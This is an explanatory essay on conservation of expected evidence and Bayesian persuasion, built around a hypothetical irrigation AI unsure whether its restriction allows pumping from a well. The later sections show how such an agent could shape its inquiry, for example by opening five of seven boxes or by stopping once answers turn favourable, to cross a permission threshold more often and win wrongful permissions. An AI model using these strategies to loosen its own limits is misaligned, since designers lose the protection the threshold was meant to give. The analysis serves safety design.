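# Conservation of expected evidence and whether a Bayesian agent can expect its own restrictions to loosen

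## The theorem, and an agent unsure what its restriction covers

According to conservation of expected evidence, a theorem of probability theory, an agent's current confidence in a claim equals the average of the confidence it would have after looking at new evidence. To compute that average, the agent lists the results it might see, works out how confident it would be after each one, and weights each figure by the probability of that result. Even an agent that is certain its confidence will change cannot expect it, on average, to rise or fall.

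The theorem holds for Bayesian agents, which express their uncertainty as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule. It matters for the design of AI systems because designers often state a restriction, a limit on what an agent may do, in words or concepts that can be read in more than one way. An agent that would do better under the permissive reading might come to believe that reading over time, which would loosen the restriction without anyone changing its wording. The theorem applies most directly to whether a Bayesian agent can expect this to happen to itself, which is a narrower question than whether it will happen.

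### The irrigation agent

Suppose a farm uses an AI agent to water its fields, and the designer has told it to "take no water from the river". A few metres from the bank is an old well, which the designer never mentioned and which may be fed by the river. Under the strict reading of the instruction, the well counts as river water and the agent must not use it, while under the lax reading the agent may pump from it. The summer is dry, so the agent could save more of the crop by using the well.

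The agent does not know which reading the designer intended. It gives the lax reading a credence of 0.3 and the strict reading 0.7. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two norms for credences. Probabilism requires that an agent's credences at any one time be non-negative, that its credences in the separate possibilities sum to 1, and that its credence in any claim equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. The Principle of Conditionalization requires that when the agent learns evidence E, it set its credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and multiply the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The credences in any two possibilities that fit E therefore keep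 the same ratio.

Bayes' rule gives the result of that procedure as a formula. Write L for the lax reading, S for the strict one, and P(L | E) for the probability of L given E:

P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) / P(E)

The denominator comes from the law of total probability, by which the agent finds how likely a result is by adding up the ways it could come about:

P(E) = P(E | L) × P(L) + P(E | S) × P(S)

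### The proof

Let the agent run some experiment, meaning any way of getting evidence that it can describe by how likely each result is if the lax reading is correct and if it is not. Call the possible results E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ, and suppose that exactly one of them will occur. The credence the agent expects to have afterwards is the sum, over all the results, of the probability of the result times the credence it would lead to:

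Expected later credence in L = Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(L | Eᵢ)

Each term in the sum is just the probability that L is true and Eᵢ occurs, so

Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(L | Eᵢ) = Σ P(L and Eᵢ) = P(L)

The last step uses the law of total probability again. Exactly one of the results must occur, so the probabilities of L occurring together with each result add up to the probability of L.

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give this proof and a second one that uses Bayes' rule. Substituting the rule into the sum cancels every P(Eᵢ) and leaves P(L) multiplied by Σ P(Eᵢ | L), which is 1 because some result must occur if L is true. The second proof makes it easier to see why redesigning the experiment does not help. Raising the chance of one result under the lax reading lowers the chances of the others by the same total. They also prove a kind of converse. If an agent's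 responses to the full data average, within every event it might learn, to the credences Bayes' rule assigns after that event, then those responses must follow Bayes' rule themselves, except on outcomes that have probability zero.

The proof holds for any number of results and any length of inquiry. Metodiev and colleagues point out that the average is the same whether the agent looks ahead to the next observation or to the next hundred billion.

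### A test that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the irrigation agent can ask the designer's former assistant which reading the designer had in mind. The assistant answers correctly 80% of the time, whichever reading is the true one. Before asking, the agent can set out four possibilities:

| | Assistant answers "lax" | Assistant answers "strict" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax reading correct | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.30 |
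| Strict reading correct | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If the answer is "lax", the agent discards the right-hand column of answers and rescales the left-hand one. Its credence in the lax reading becomes 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If the answer is "strict", its credence becomes 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. The agent expects these answers with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62, so its expected credence after hearing the answer is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3, the same as its current credence. A favourable answer would more than double the agent's credence, but the agent has no reason to raise it before hearing the answer.

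The favourable answer would raise the credence by about 0.33 and the unfavourable one would lower it by about 0.20, but the fall is more probable, and each change multiplied by its probability is 0.126. The same balance holds when the changes differ more in size. Suppose the agent can search the farm's old correspondence for a letter in which the designer forbids use of the well. There is a 20% chance that the letter exists and the agent finds it if the strict reading is correct, and no such letter exists if the lax reading is correct. The search then has a 14% chance of finding the letter, which would lower the credence in the lax reading from 0.3 to 0, and an 86% chance of finding nothing, which would raise it to about 0.35.

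So the agent can be 86% sure that its credence in the lax reading is about to go up, and the theorem still holds, because "expected" refers to the probability-weighted average, not to what is likely. The small, probable rise (0.049 × 0.86) and the large, improbable fall (0.3 × 0.14) each come to about 0.042, so they cancel.

Metodiev and colleagues work through a statistical case with the same structure. An analyst gives equal credence to two hypotheses: that a process succeeds half the time, and that its success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Five successes in a row raise the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis to about 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that credence by about 0.06, while a failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24. The upward trend will probably continue for at least one more trial, but the larger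 drop after a failure exactly offsets the likely gain, so the expected change in credence is zero.

The weights in all these averages are the agent's own probabilities. An onlooker who already knew what the designer meant would use different weights and get a different average.

### The name, and what the theorem asks of an agent over time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the theorem the name used in AI safety writing in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He made clear in the discussion below the essay that he had coined the phrase but not discovered the law. His opening example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but they took calm as proof too, because they believed witches put on a bold front. If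 fear raises the probability of guilt, calm must lower it. The irrigation agent would make the same mistake if it took a "yes" from the assistant as permission and a "no" as a sign that the assistant had misunderstood the question, and became more confident in the lax reading after either answer.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that no strategy for gathering evidence lets a true Bayesian legitimately expect, on average, to become more confident in "a fixed proposition" than it is now. A test of a theory may well come out in the theory's favour, but the agent cannot look for evidence that will confirm the theory on average. A commenter added that an agent can still change how widely its future credences are spread. Someone who is 50% confident that a ball is under a cup can lift the cup and be sure of ending at 0% or 100%, but their expected confidence beforehand is still 50%.

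Probabilists had the idea long before and called it a martingale, meaning a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Metodiev and colleagues quote a 1971 passage in which the mathematician Joseph Doob described a person learning about the world as playing a fair game against nature. A Bayesian agent's credence in a fixed claim is a martingale under the agent's own probabilities. Philosophers call this property the reflection principle, after Bas van Fraassen, and Dorst (2023), in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, treats the two names as interchangeable.

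One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the equations describe a single moment and so imply nothing about what happens when new information arrives. The proof does use only credences that the agent has before the experiment, including conditional ones, such as the 0.63 it now gives to the lax reading on the supposition that the assistant answers "lax". Probabilism, which requires credences to be coherent, is enough for that. To predict the credence the agent will have next week, we must also assume that it will update as Conditionalization requires. Yudkowsky replied that it should, because the conditional credence held before the evidence describes the belief one ought to hold after seeing it.

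### How the agent can hold its restriction

The theorem is about credences. How the agent's credence in the lax reading affects its behaviour depends on how the designer implemented the restriction. The designer could implement the instruction about the river in several ways.

The agent might value actually keeping the restriction, in which case it counts taking river water as a loss even if no one, including the agent, ever finds out that the well was river water. If the saved crop is worth 1 unit and breaking the restriction is a loss of 4, then at a credence of 0.3 in the lax reading, pumping brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the agent does not pump. It would pump only above a credence of 0.75, a threshold that would change with the crop's value. If the agent pumps at 0.8 and the strict reading is correct, it has failed by its own standard. Bengio, Cohen and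 colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, make a related distinction between harm that occurs and harm that a monitoring system records. An agent might reach a state in which harm has occurred but the record shows none. An irrigation agent that values actually keeping the restriction would place no value on a clean log if the water had come from the river.

A designer could instead give the agent a permission threshold, a rule that lets it act once its credence in the lax reading reaches a set level. If that level is 0.6, the agent may not pump today, but a single favourable answer from the assistant would raise its credence to 0.63 and permit it to pump. Under this rule, the agent need not care about the river. It wants to save the crop, and its credence determines whether it may pump. We discuss later what the agent could gain by choosing its experiments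 with the threshold in mind.

Some current AI safety proposals use similar threshold rules. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study a guardrail that rejects actions too likely to violate an unknown safety constraint. The constraint can be in natural language, with the probabilities reflecting uncertainty about its meaning. The researchers base their bounds on a cautious but plausible theory of the world instead of the average over all theories. More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not.) In both proposals the probabilities come from a separate predictor,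 whereas the irrigation agent both makes the predictions and runs the pump.

The restriction can also be a target that the agent learns from feedback. Each evening the designer inspects the fields and marks the day's watering acceptable or unacceptable, and the agent aims to satisfy whatever rule it ends up learning from those marks. The marks are evidence about what the designer wants, but they also determine what the agent will be trying to do next month. A mistaken mark therefore changes this agent's target, whereas an agent that values the actual restriction would treat the mark as misleading evidence about the well.

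### Self-serving belief change

The agent's credence in the lax reading can rise for good reason. If the designer writes to say that the well is fine, the credence should go up, and the benefit to the agent is incidental. In this example, a rise is self-serving when it happens because the lax reading would let the agent use the well, and when it is larger than the evidence about the designer's meaning supports.

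The definition depends on what caused the change, so a change can be self-serving even if the agent ends up with the right answer. Suppose that during a drought the agent learns only that the crop is failing, and raises its probability that the well is allowed from 0.3 to 0.7. Even if the designer did mean to allow the well, the change is self-serving, because the state of the crop is not evidence about what the designer meant by "the river".

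## The case that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its restriction to loosen

So far, the irrigation agent has faced one experiment at a time. It could ask the designer's former assistant about the well or search the old correspondence, and either way its expected credence in the lax reading stayed at 0.3. But an agent that would gain from using the well could also choose whom to ask, which files to open and in what order. The case that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its restriction to loosen must also show that these choices do not raise its expected credence in the lax reading.

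### Letting the agent choose its inquiry

Let *a* stand for a complete plan of inquiry. The plan can have branches, such as "ask the assistant, and search the letters if the answer is 'strict'". Its possible results E₁ to Eₙ are the complete records the agent might have at the end, and exactly one of them will occur. The earlier proof works just as well with probabilities that are conditional on the agent following the plan:

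Σ P(Eᵢ | a) × P(L | Eᵢ and a) = P(L | a)

The left side is the credence the agent expects to end up with if it follows the plan. The right side is its credence in the lax reading, given that it follows the plan. If the choice of plan is not evidence about what the designer meant, P(L | a) equals P(L), which is 0.3. The expected later credence is therefore 0.3 for every such plan, including plans with a rule for when to stop asking.

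The proviso about the choice of plan matters because an agent's own actions can be evidence. Suppose the irrigation agent believes that the designer shaped its habits with the instruction in mind. It thinks there is a 50% chance that it would ask about the well if the lax reading is correct, and a 25% chance if the strict reading is correct. Its credence in the lax reading is then 0.15 / 0.325, or about 0.46, conditional on asking, even before anyone answers, and 0.15 / 0.675, or about 0.22, conditional on not asking. The expected credence differs between the two actions, but the average, weighted by the probability of each action, is still 0.3.

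### What makes an inquiry biased

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, the philosopher Bernhard Salow argues that nobody can intentionally bias their own inquiry. He imagines someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, even if they don't. This person might try talking mainly to people likely to think well of him and avoiding the harsher comments online. The irrigation agent is in a similar position if it would benefit from believing the lax reading whether or not that reading is correct.

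Salow judges an inquiry by the evidence it produces, not by the opinions the inquirer ends up with. Someone could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans, and might then be more likely to believe the claim after reading both. That would exploit a known flaw in the reader without changing the evidence. Salow argues that if such tricks counted as biased inquiry, biased inquiry would be hard to distinguish from hypnosis or brainwashing.

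His definition compares how well the evidence supports a claim before and after the inquiry. For each possible result, take the later support minus the present support. Then average these differences, weighting each by the probability of its result:

Bias towards L = Σ P(Eᵢ | a) × (support for L after Eᵢ − support for L now)

An inquiry is biased towards the claim if this sum is positive, against it if the sum is negative, and unbiased if it is zero. The probabilities come from what the inquirer knows at the start, so two people can disagree about whether the same inquiry is biased.

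The clearest case of bias would be an inquiry that is certain to yield evidence for the claim. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, examine the opposite case, in which an investigator designs an experiment that is certain to make a hypothesis less probable, and give sufficient conditions under which this cannot happen. Salow's definition also covers less blatant cases, such as an inquiry that will probably produce strong evidence for the claim and has only a small chance of producing weak evidence against it. An inquiry that is certain to settle the question is unbiased. For example, if the lax reading starts with support of 0.3, there is a 30% chance that its support rises by 0.7 and a 70% chance that it falls by 0.3, so the expected rise and the expected fall are both 0.21.

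### Reading only friendly books

Some philosophers have thought that biased inquiry is easy. Salow quotes Derek Parfit, who suggested in 2011 that people trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. They could still respond rationally to everything they read, but would run less risk of finding strong reasons against the belief.

Salow answers with the example of choosing between a creationist book and a biology textbook. A reader who picks the creationist book expects it to contain facts that evolutionary theory has trouble explaining. But a reader who is confident of this must already be confident that such facts exist, so their present view of evolution should already allow for them. The book will lower their confidence in evolution only if its case is stronger than they expected. If its case is weaker than expected, they should become more confident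 in evolution, even though the whole book argues against it.

He compares this with sitting on a jury. The prosecution has just presented a fairly compelling case, but the jurors should keep an open mind, because they knew the prosecution would mention only incriminating facts, and those facts were no more damning than they expected. Someone who did not know how the prosecution had selected the facts would reasonably take them as evidence of guilt. If the defence then presents a weaker case than the jurors expected, they should conclude that the defendant is probably guilty, even though the defence spoke only in the defendant's favour.

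In both examples, the force of the evidence depends on how likely the inquirer was to encounter it if the claim is true and how likely if it is false. Someone who arranges to hear favourable evidence becomes more likely to hear it in either case, so hearing it supports the claim less and not hearing it counts more strongly against it. Salow imagines a loyal friend who knows whether you are popular and agrees to tell you if you are and to keep quiet if you are not. The arrangement is useless as a source of comfort, because you would know that the friend's silence meant you were not popular.

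Salow accepts that these examples are "not a knock-down argument", since a more ingenious scheme might succeed. He therefore adds a formal result by restating the equation for a chosen plan in terms of evidential support. Under assumptions set out below, the expected change in support is zero whatever the inquirer does. He also grants that Parfit's method might work on real people, who often give too little weight to how their evidence was selected. If so, it would work because they failed to fit their beliefs to everything they knew.

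### Asking the operator most likely to say yes

The farm employs several pump operators who knew the designer. One of them, whose bonus depends on the harvest, tends to say yes to anything that might save the crop. The irrigation agent thinks there is a 95% chance that this operator would say the well is allowed if the lax reading is correct, and an 85% chance if the strict reading is correct. It decides to ask only this operator.

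The agent expects a "yes" with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.88. A "yes" would raise its credence in the lax reading from 0.3 to 0.285 / 0.88, or about 0.32. A "no" has probability 0.12 and would lower the credence to 0.015 / 0.12 = 0.125. Choosing this operator over the assistant makes a favourable answer much more likely, but that answer is now very weak evidence for the lax reading. If the operator always said yes, a "yes" would leave the credence at exactly 0.3.

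The agent could also let someone else select the evidence it sees. Suppose the farm manager wants to use the well and offers to question three other operators, each of whom is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The manager will pass on one "yes" if any of the three gives one, and will otherwise say nothing. The chance of at least one "yes" is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if the lax reading is correct and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 if the strict reading is correct. An agent that knows about this arrangement would raise its credence in the lax reading to about 0.47 on receiving a "yes", compared with 0.63 if it had asked one operator directly and heard "yes". If the manager says nothing, the agent's credence would fall below 0.01.

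| Inquiry | Chance of a favourable result | Credence after it | Chance of an unfavourable result | Credence after it | Expected credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ask the eager operator | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Rely on the manager's selection | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 0.30 |

If the agent forgot why it had chosen the eager operator, it could gain from asking that person. If it treated the operator as being as reliable as the assistant, its credence would move to 0.63 after a "yes" and to 0.10 after a "no". The true chances of those answers are 0.88 and 0.12, so its credence would average about 0.57. An agent that remembers its reason for choosing the operator and updates correctly cannot make this mistake.

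Reinterpreting the answers would not help either. If the agent decides in advance that a "no" from the eager operator would mean little, it must also give less weight to a "yes", as Yudkowsky observed in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

### Reflection

The averaged theorem is closely related to a stronger principle that van Fraassen proposed in his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will". Reflection concerns each later credence separately. On the supposition that its credence in a claim will be *x* at some later time, an agent's credence in the claim should be *x* now:

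P(L | later credence in L is x) = x

If the irrigation agent supposes that its credence in the lax reading will be 0.63 next week, then its credence today, conditional on that supposition, should also be 0.63. The averaged version follows if the agent is sure that it will have some precise credence then.

The averaged version can hold when Reflection fails. Suppose a fault will reset the agent's credence in the lax reading overnight to 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability and regardless of what the designer meant. The expected credence is still 0.3. But if the agent supposes that the fault will set its credence to 0.5, its credence in the lax reading should still be 0.3, because the fault is unrelated to what the designer meant. Reflection therefore requires the agent to treat its later credence as informed, whereas the averaged version requires only that the possible changes balance, which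 is enough to stop the agent from expecting its restriction to loosen on average.

Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, later gave a more general version of the principle that also covers people with imprecise opinions. Under this version, an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may hold later. In his example, a weather forecaster's evening forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, but the forecaster's own manual for overnight updates would bring the figure below 20% by morning, whatever data came in. The evening forecast is then defective by the forecaster's own standards, because it is a poor estimate of the morning one.

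If the irrigation agent applied this general principle only to its credence in the lax reading, it could still expect that credence to rise. The agent could be at 0.3 today and expect to be at 0.6 with probability 0.9 and at 0.1 with probability 0.1. Today's credence lies between the two possible future values, as the principle requires, but the expected future credence is 0.55. Van Fraassen rules this out by applying the principle to the expected value of a bet as well.

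For the irrigation agent, the bet could pay 0.4 if the lax reading is correct and lose 0.6 if it is not, and be called off unless the agent's credence in the lax reading tomorrow is 0.6. If that credence is 0.6, the agent will value the bet at 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Otherwise the bet is off and its value is again 0. Since the agent will value the bet at zero tomorrow whatever its credence is, it must value the bet at zero today. Its credence today, conditional on tomorrow's credence being 0.6, must therefore also be 0.6. The same reasoning works for any other figure and yields the 1984 principle, provided that the agent has precise credences and knows what they are at the time.

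An agent that updates by Conditionalization automatically satisfies the general principle. Van Fraassen does not think rationality requires updating only in this way, and he offers Reflection as a weaker demand on agents that do not. This extends the case against expected loosening to agents that have no fixed rule for updating but can still endorse how they change their minds.

The best-known objection comes from the story of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to make him think he should steer towards the rocks. He seems right not to adopt that opinion in advance. Van Fraassen replies that Ulysses should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons if he will still be in control of his judgement. If he will not be, van Fraassen argues, whatever he says under the song's influence is not really his opinion, so Reflection does not apply to it. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend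 the principle so that it covers only changes the agent regards as reasonable.

Either answer preserves Reflection as a standard for rational agents but makes Reflection less useful for predicting what an agent will do. If the irrigation agent foresees that a long drought will distort its judgement about the well, Reflection does not make the distortion any less likely. Salow avoids the objection by stating his result in terms of what the evidence will support, so a foreseen lapse in reasoning is not a counterexample. However, his result then applies to the agent's credence only if the agent follows its evidence.

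### What the result assumes

The argument needs an agent that updates by Conditionalization, or at least one whose later credences match what its evidence supports. It also makes seven further assumptions:

- The claim is fixed. The lax reading is a claim about what the designer meant when writing the instruction, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the claim were about what the designer will say next month, the agent might be able to influence the answer.
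- The agent takes account of how its evidence was selected. It need not be certain about this, as long as it assigns probabilities to the ways the selection might have worked and uses them when it updates.
- The agent loses no information. Salow describes someone who asks a friend to tell her in a year's time that she is popular, knowing that she will have forgotten the request by then. An irrigation agent with a log that resets each month could leave itself a similar message about the well.
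- The agent discovers no new possibilities. Every reading and every result that it will ever consider must already have a place in the sum. The sum would leave out a third reading that the agent thinks of later, such as one on which the well counts as river water only when the river is high.
- The agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows logically from what it believes. It therefore cannot change its credence just by thinking for longer about the word "river". Salow leaves open whether someone could bias an inquiry that consists only of thinking.
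- The choice of inquiry is not itself evidence about the claim. Otherwise the expected credence can differ from one action to another, as it did for the agent with shaped habits.
- The agent can identify its evidence. After the inquiry, it must be able to tell which of the possible results it has received. Salow calls the general form of this requirement the access principle, and he acknowledges that accepting it is a radical step.

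Salow's proof also assumes that the inquiry has finitely many possible results, that support takes exact values, and that the agent is certain how strongly each result would support the claim. He considers the whole set of idealisations adequate for many ordinary investigations. But he notes that Kadane and colleagues showed in 1996 that similar principles can fail in models that relax some of them.

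If all the assumptions hold, every plan of inquiry open to the irrigation agent over the summer leaves its expected credence in the lax reading at 0.3. The agent may still come to believe that the well is allowed, and it may even think that a small rise in its credence is likely. But it cannot coherently hold a credence of 0.3 now and predict that its credence will average 0.45 by autumn. If that prediction is well founded, either the agent's credence should already be 0.45 or the agent expects one of the assumptions to fail. The value of the crop is not part of the calculation, so the average would stay at 0.3 even if a drought doubled what the agent stood to gain from the well.

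## What an agent can gain by choosing which experiments to run

Whichever inquiry the irrigation agent chooses, its expected final credence in the lax reading is 0.3. But permission to pump depends on whether the credence it ends up with passes a threshold, and inquiries with the same expected credence can differ widely in how often they end above that threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the agent can change its chance of getting permission by choosing what to investigate and how far to pursue it.

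### Five boxes out of seven

Suppose the designer's letters fill seven boxes. If the strict reading is correct, exactly one box holds a letter that forbids use of the well, and the agent thinks each box is equally likely to be the one. If the lax reading is correct, there is no such letter. An agent that opens all seven boxes learns which reading is correct. Its credence in the lax reading ends at 1 with probability 0.3 and at 0 with probability 0.7, so it gets permission 30% of the time, and only when the designer meant to allow use of the well.

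Now suppose the agent opens five boxes and stops. It will find nothing if the lax reading is correct. If the strict reading is correct, it still has a 2/7 chance of finding nothing, because the letter may be in one of the two unopened boxes. The probability of an empty search is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, and an empty search raises the agent's credence in the lax reading to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is just enough for permission. In the other half of cases, it finds the letter and its credence drops to 0. The average is still 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

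The shorter search raises the chance of permission from 0.3 to 0.5. The extra 0.2 consists entirely of wrongful permissions, cases in which the strict reading is correct but the agent missed the letter. If the agent instead asks the designer's former assistant a single question, the chance of permission is 0.38, of which 0.14 is wrongful.

The agent reasons correctly in the five-box search. When it starts pumping, it gives the strict reading a 40% probability, which is what its evidence supports. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.6 accepts a risk of up to 40% on each permission, but may have expected the agent's credence to be much higher for most permissions. Whether the agent would want the shorter search depends on how it holds its restriction, but the theorem does not rule that search out.

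### Bayesian persuasion

Economists study this kind of choice with two people instead of one agent. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver understands how the information was produced and responds rationally. The founding example is from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a credence of 0.3 in guilt. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the result in full.

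An investigation that always revealed whether the defendant was guilty would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always incriminates guilty defendants and incriminates innocent ones with probability 3/7. An incriminating result then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. It raises the judge's credence in guilt to exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

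The judge gets no benefit from this investigation. With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge correctly acquits 40% of defendants and convicts the other 60%, half of them correctly, so the judge is still right 70% of the time.

In the irrigation example, the agent chooses what to investigate, as the prosecutor does, and the threshold rule corresponds to the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once it exists. This is a strong assumption about two people, but a single agent with an intact memory easily satisfies it, because the agent cannot hide a result from itself.

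Kamenica and Gentzkow show that some experiment can produce any set of later credences, with any probabilities, as long as their probability-weighted average equals the present credence. The best experiment can then be found using a graph with the later credence on the horizontal axis and the payoff at that credence on the vertical axis. For an agent that wants only permission, the payoff is 0 below a credence of 0.6 and 1 from there up. An experiment with two possible results corresponds to two points on this graph, and its expected payoff is the height, at the present credence, of the straight line between them. The highest expected payoff available is the height, at the present credence, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. Here that curve rises in a straight line from 0 at credence 0 to 1 at credence 0.6, and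 then stays flat. At a present credence of 0.3, the highest expected payoff is therefore 0.5.

The geometry also explains the form of the best experiment. An unfavourable result should leave the agent certain of the strict reading, because any credence left in the other reading is too small to bring permission and could have made a favourable result more likely. A favourable result should raise that credence exactly to the threshold, because anything beyond it is wasted in the same way. After such an experiment, the agent has no use for further evidence. If it has found the letter, no further evidence can bring permission. If five boxes were empty, it already has permission, and opening a sixth would bring a 20% chance of finding the letter and losing permission.

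A real agent can use only the sources of evidence on the farm, and it may find none with the right probabilities. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the sender as deciding how much to blur the most informative evidence available, which an agent can do, for example, by leaving two boxes shut.

### The ceiling on the chance of permission

The figure of 0.5 follows from a short argument that works for any present credence p and threshold t. The expected later credence is p. Results that reach the threshold contribute at least t times their total probability to that average, and no other result can contribute less than zero. So

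p ≥ t × P(later credence ≥ t), and therefore P(later credence ≥ t) ≤ p / t

The ceiling of p / t on the chance of permission follows from Markov's inequality. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.6, it is 0.5. The strict reading is correct in at most a fraction 1 − t of permissions, so the chance of a wrongful permission is at most (p / t) × (1 − t), which is 0.2 here.

Markov's inequality covers a single look at the credence when the inquiry ends. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, gives the same bound for an agent that checks its credence after every letter or conversation and pumps as soon as it is high enough. If a quantity starts at 1, never goes below zero and is a martingale, the probability that it ever reaches b is at most 1 / b, however long it runs. The irrigation agent's credence divided by 0.3 is such a quantity, and reaching the threshold means reaching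 b = 2, so the probability of ever reaching it is at most 1/2. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents the result as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. It implies that a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting until he has won the casino's whole capital will probably fail.

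*Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) treats the decision to stop as part of the plan and halts the process when it first crosses the threshold. Halting a fair game does not make it favourable, so the average is unchanged and the Markov argument applies to the halted process.

More recently, de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, worked out exactly why a process falls short of the ceiling. They list three causes: the process may overshoot the mark when it crosses, it may drift downwards on average, and it may keep some value on paths that never cross. For an agent that updates by Conditionalization, the drift is zero. Multiplied through by 0.3, their identity becomes

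0.3 = 0.6 × P(permission) + overshoot + credence left over

Here the overshoot is the average amount by which credence exceeds 0.6, counting results without permission as zero. The credence left over is what results that fall short of 0.6 contribute to the average credence.

| Inquiry | 0.6 × chance of permission | Overshoot | Credence left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open all seven boxes | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |
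| Ask the assistant once | 0.228 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Open five boxes | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The same identity gives a lower ceiling, (p − f) / (t − f), when evidence against the lax reading is never conclusive enough to push the credence below some floor f above zero. With a floor of 0.1, the irrigation agent could get permission at most 40% of the time. De la Peña and colleagues also give a version for processes that drift upwards, which adds the expected drift before crossing to the starting value. If faulty updating raised the agent's credence by 0.06 on average before it reached the threshold, the ceiling would rise from 0.5 to 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6.

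These probabilities are the agent's own. A designer who knows that the strict reading is correct will want to know the chance of permission given that reading, and Ville's inequality bounds this too. For the probability of the lax reading to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, its odds must rise from 3/7 to 3/2, a factor of 3.5. If the strict reading is correct, the factor by which the evidence has multiplied the odds is a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 3.5 is at most 1/3.5, or 2/7. This is also the chance that the five-box search misses the letter. The bound requires the agent to be right about how likely each piece of evidence is under the strict reading.

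### Deciding when to stop

The agent can approach the ceiling with ordinary evidence by choosing when to stop collecting it. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes a perfectly rational person who investigates a question further only when the present evidence is unwelcome. Kelly expects this policy to skew the person's beliefs towards those that are useful to hold, even though each belief fits the evidence at every moment.

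Salow discusses the case in a note, imagining someone who cares only whether the evidence for their own popularity reaches a support of 0.9, and who keeps inquiring until it does. He agrees that this raises the person's chance of getting what they want, but says the inquiry may still be unbiased by his definition. Both claims can be true because Kelly's skew is in how many beliefs pass the threshold, while Salow's definition concerns the average change in support. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts at 0.5 has at most a 56% chance of ever reaching 0.9, and achieving that maximum means a 44% chance of ending near zero.

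Suppose the irrigation agent can question several pump operators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the first answer is "lax", the agent's credence in the lax reading rises to 0.63 and it stops asking. If the first answer is "strict", it keeps asking until "lax" answers outnumber "strict" ones. With three operators to ask, it gets permission with probability 0.93 if the lax reading is correct and 0.23 if it is not, or 0.44 overall. With an unlimited supply of operators, "lax" answers are certain to take the lead eventually if the lax reading is correct, and have a 1/4 chance of doing so if it is not. The overall chance of permission is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.475, which includes a 0.175 chance that the agent gets permission when the lax reading is wrong.

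This falls slightly short of 0.5 because the credence jumps to 0.63 when it crosses the threshold. Less reliable sources can reduce the overshoot. If each operator were right only 51% of the time, the agent would need 32 more "lax" answers than "strict" ones, but its credence would stop at about 0.607 and its chance of permission would be 0.495. An agent that seeks permission can therefore do better with many weak tests than with a few strong ones, if it has the time.

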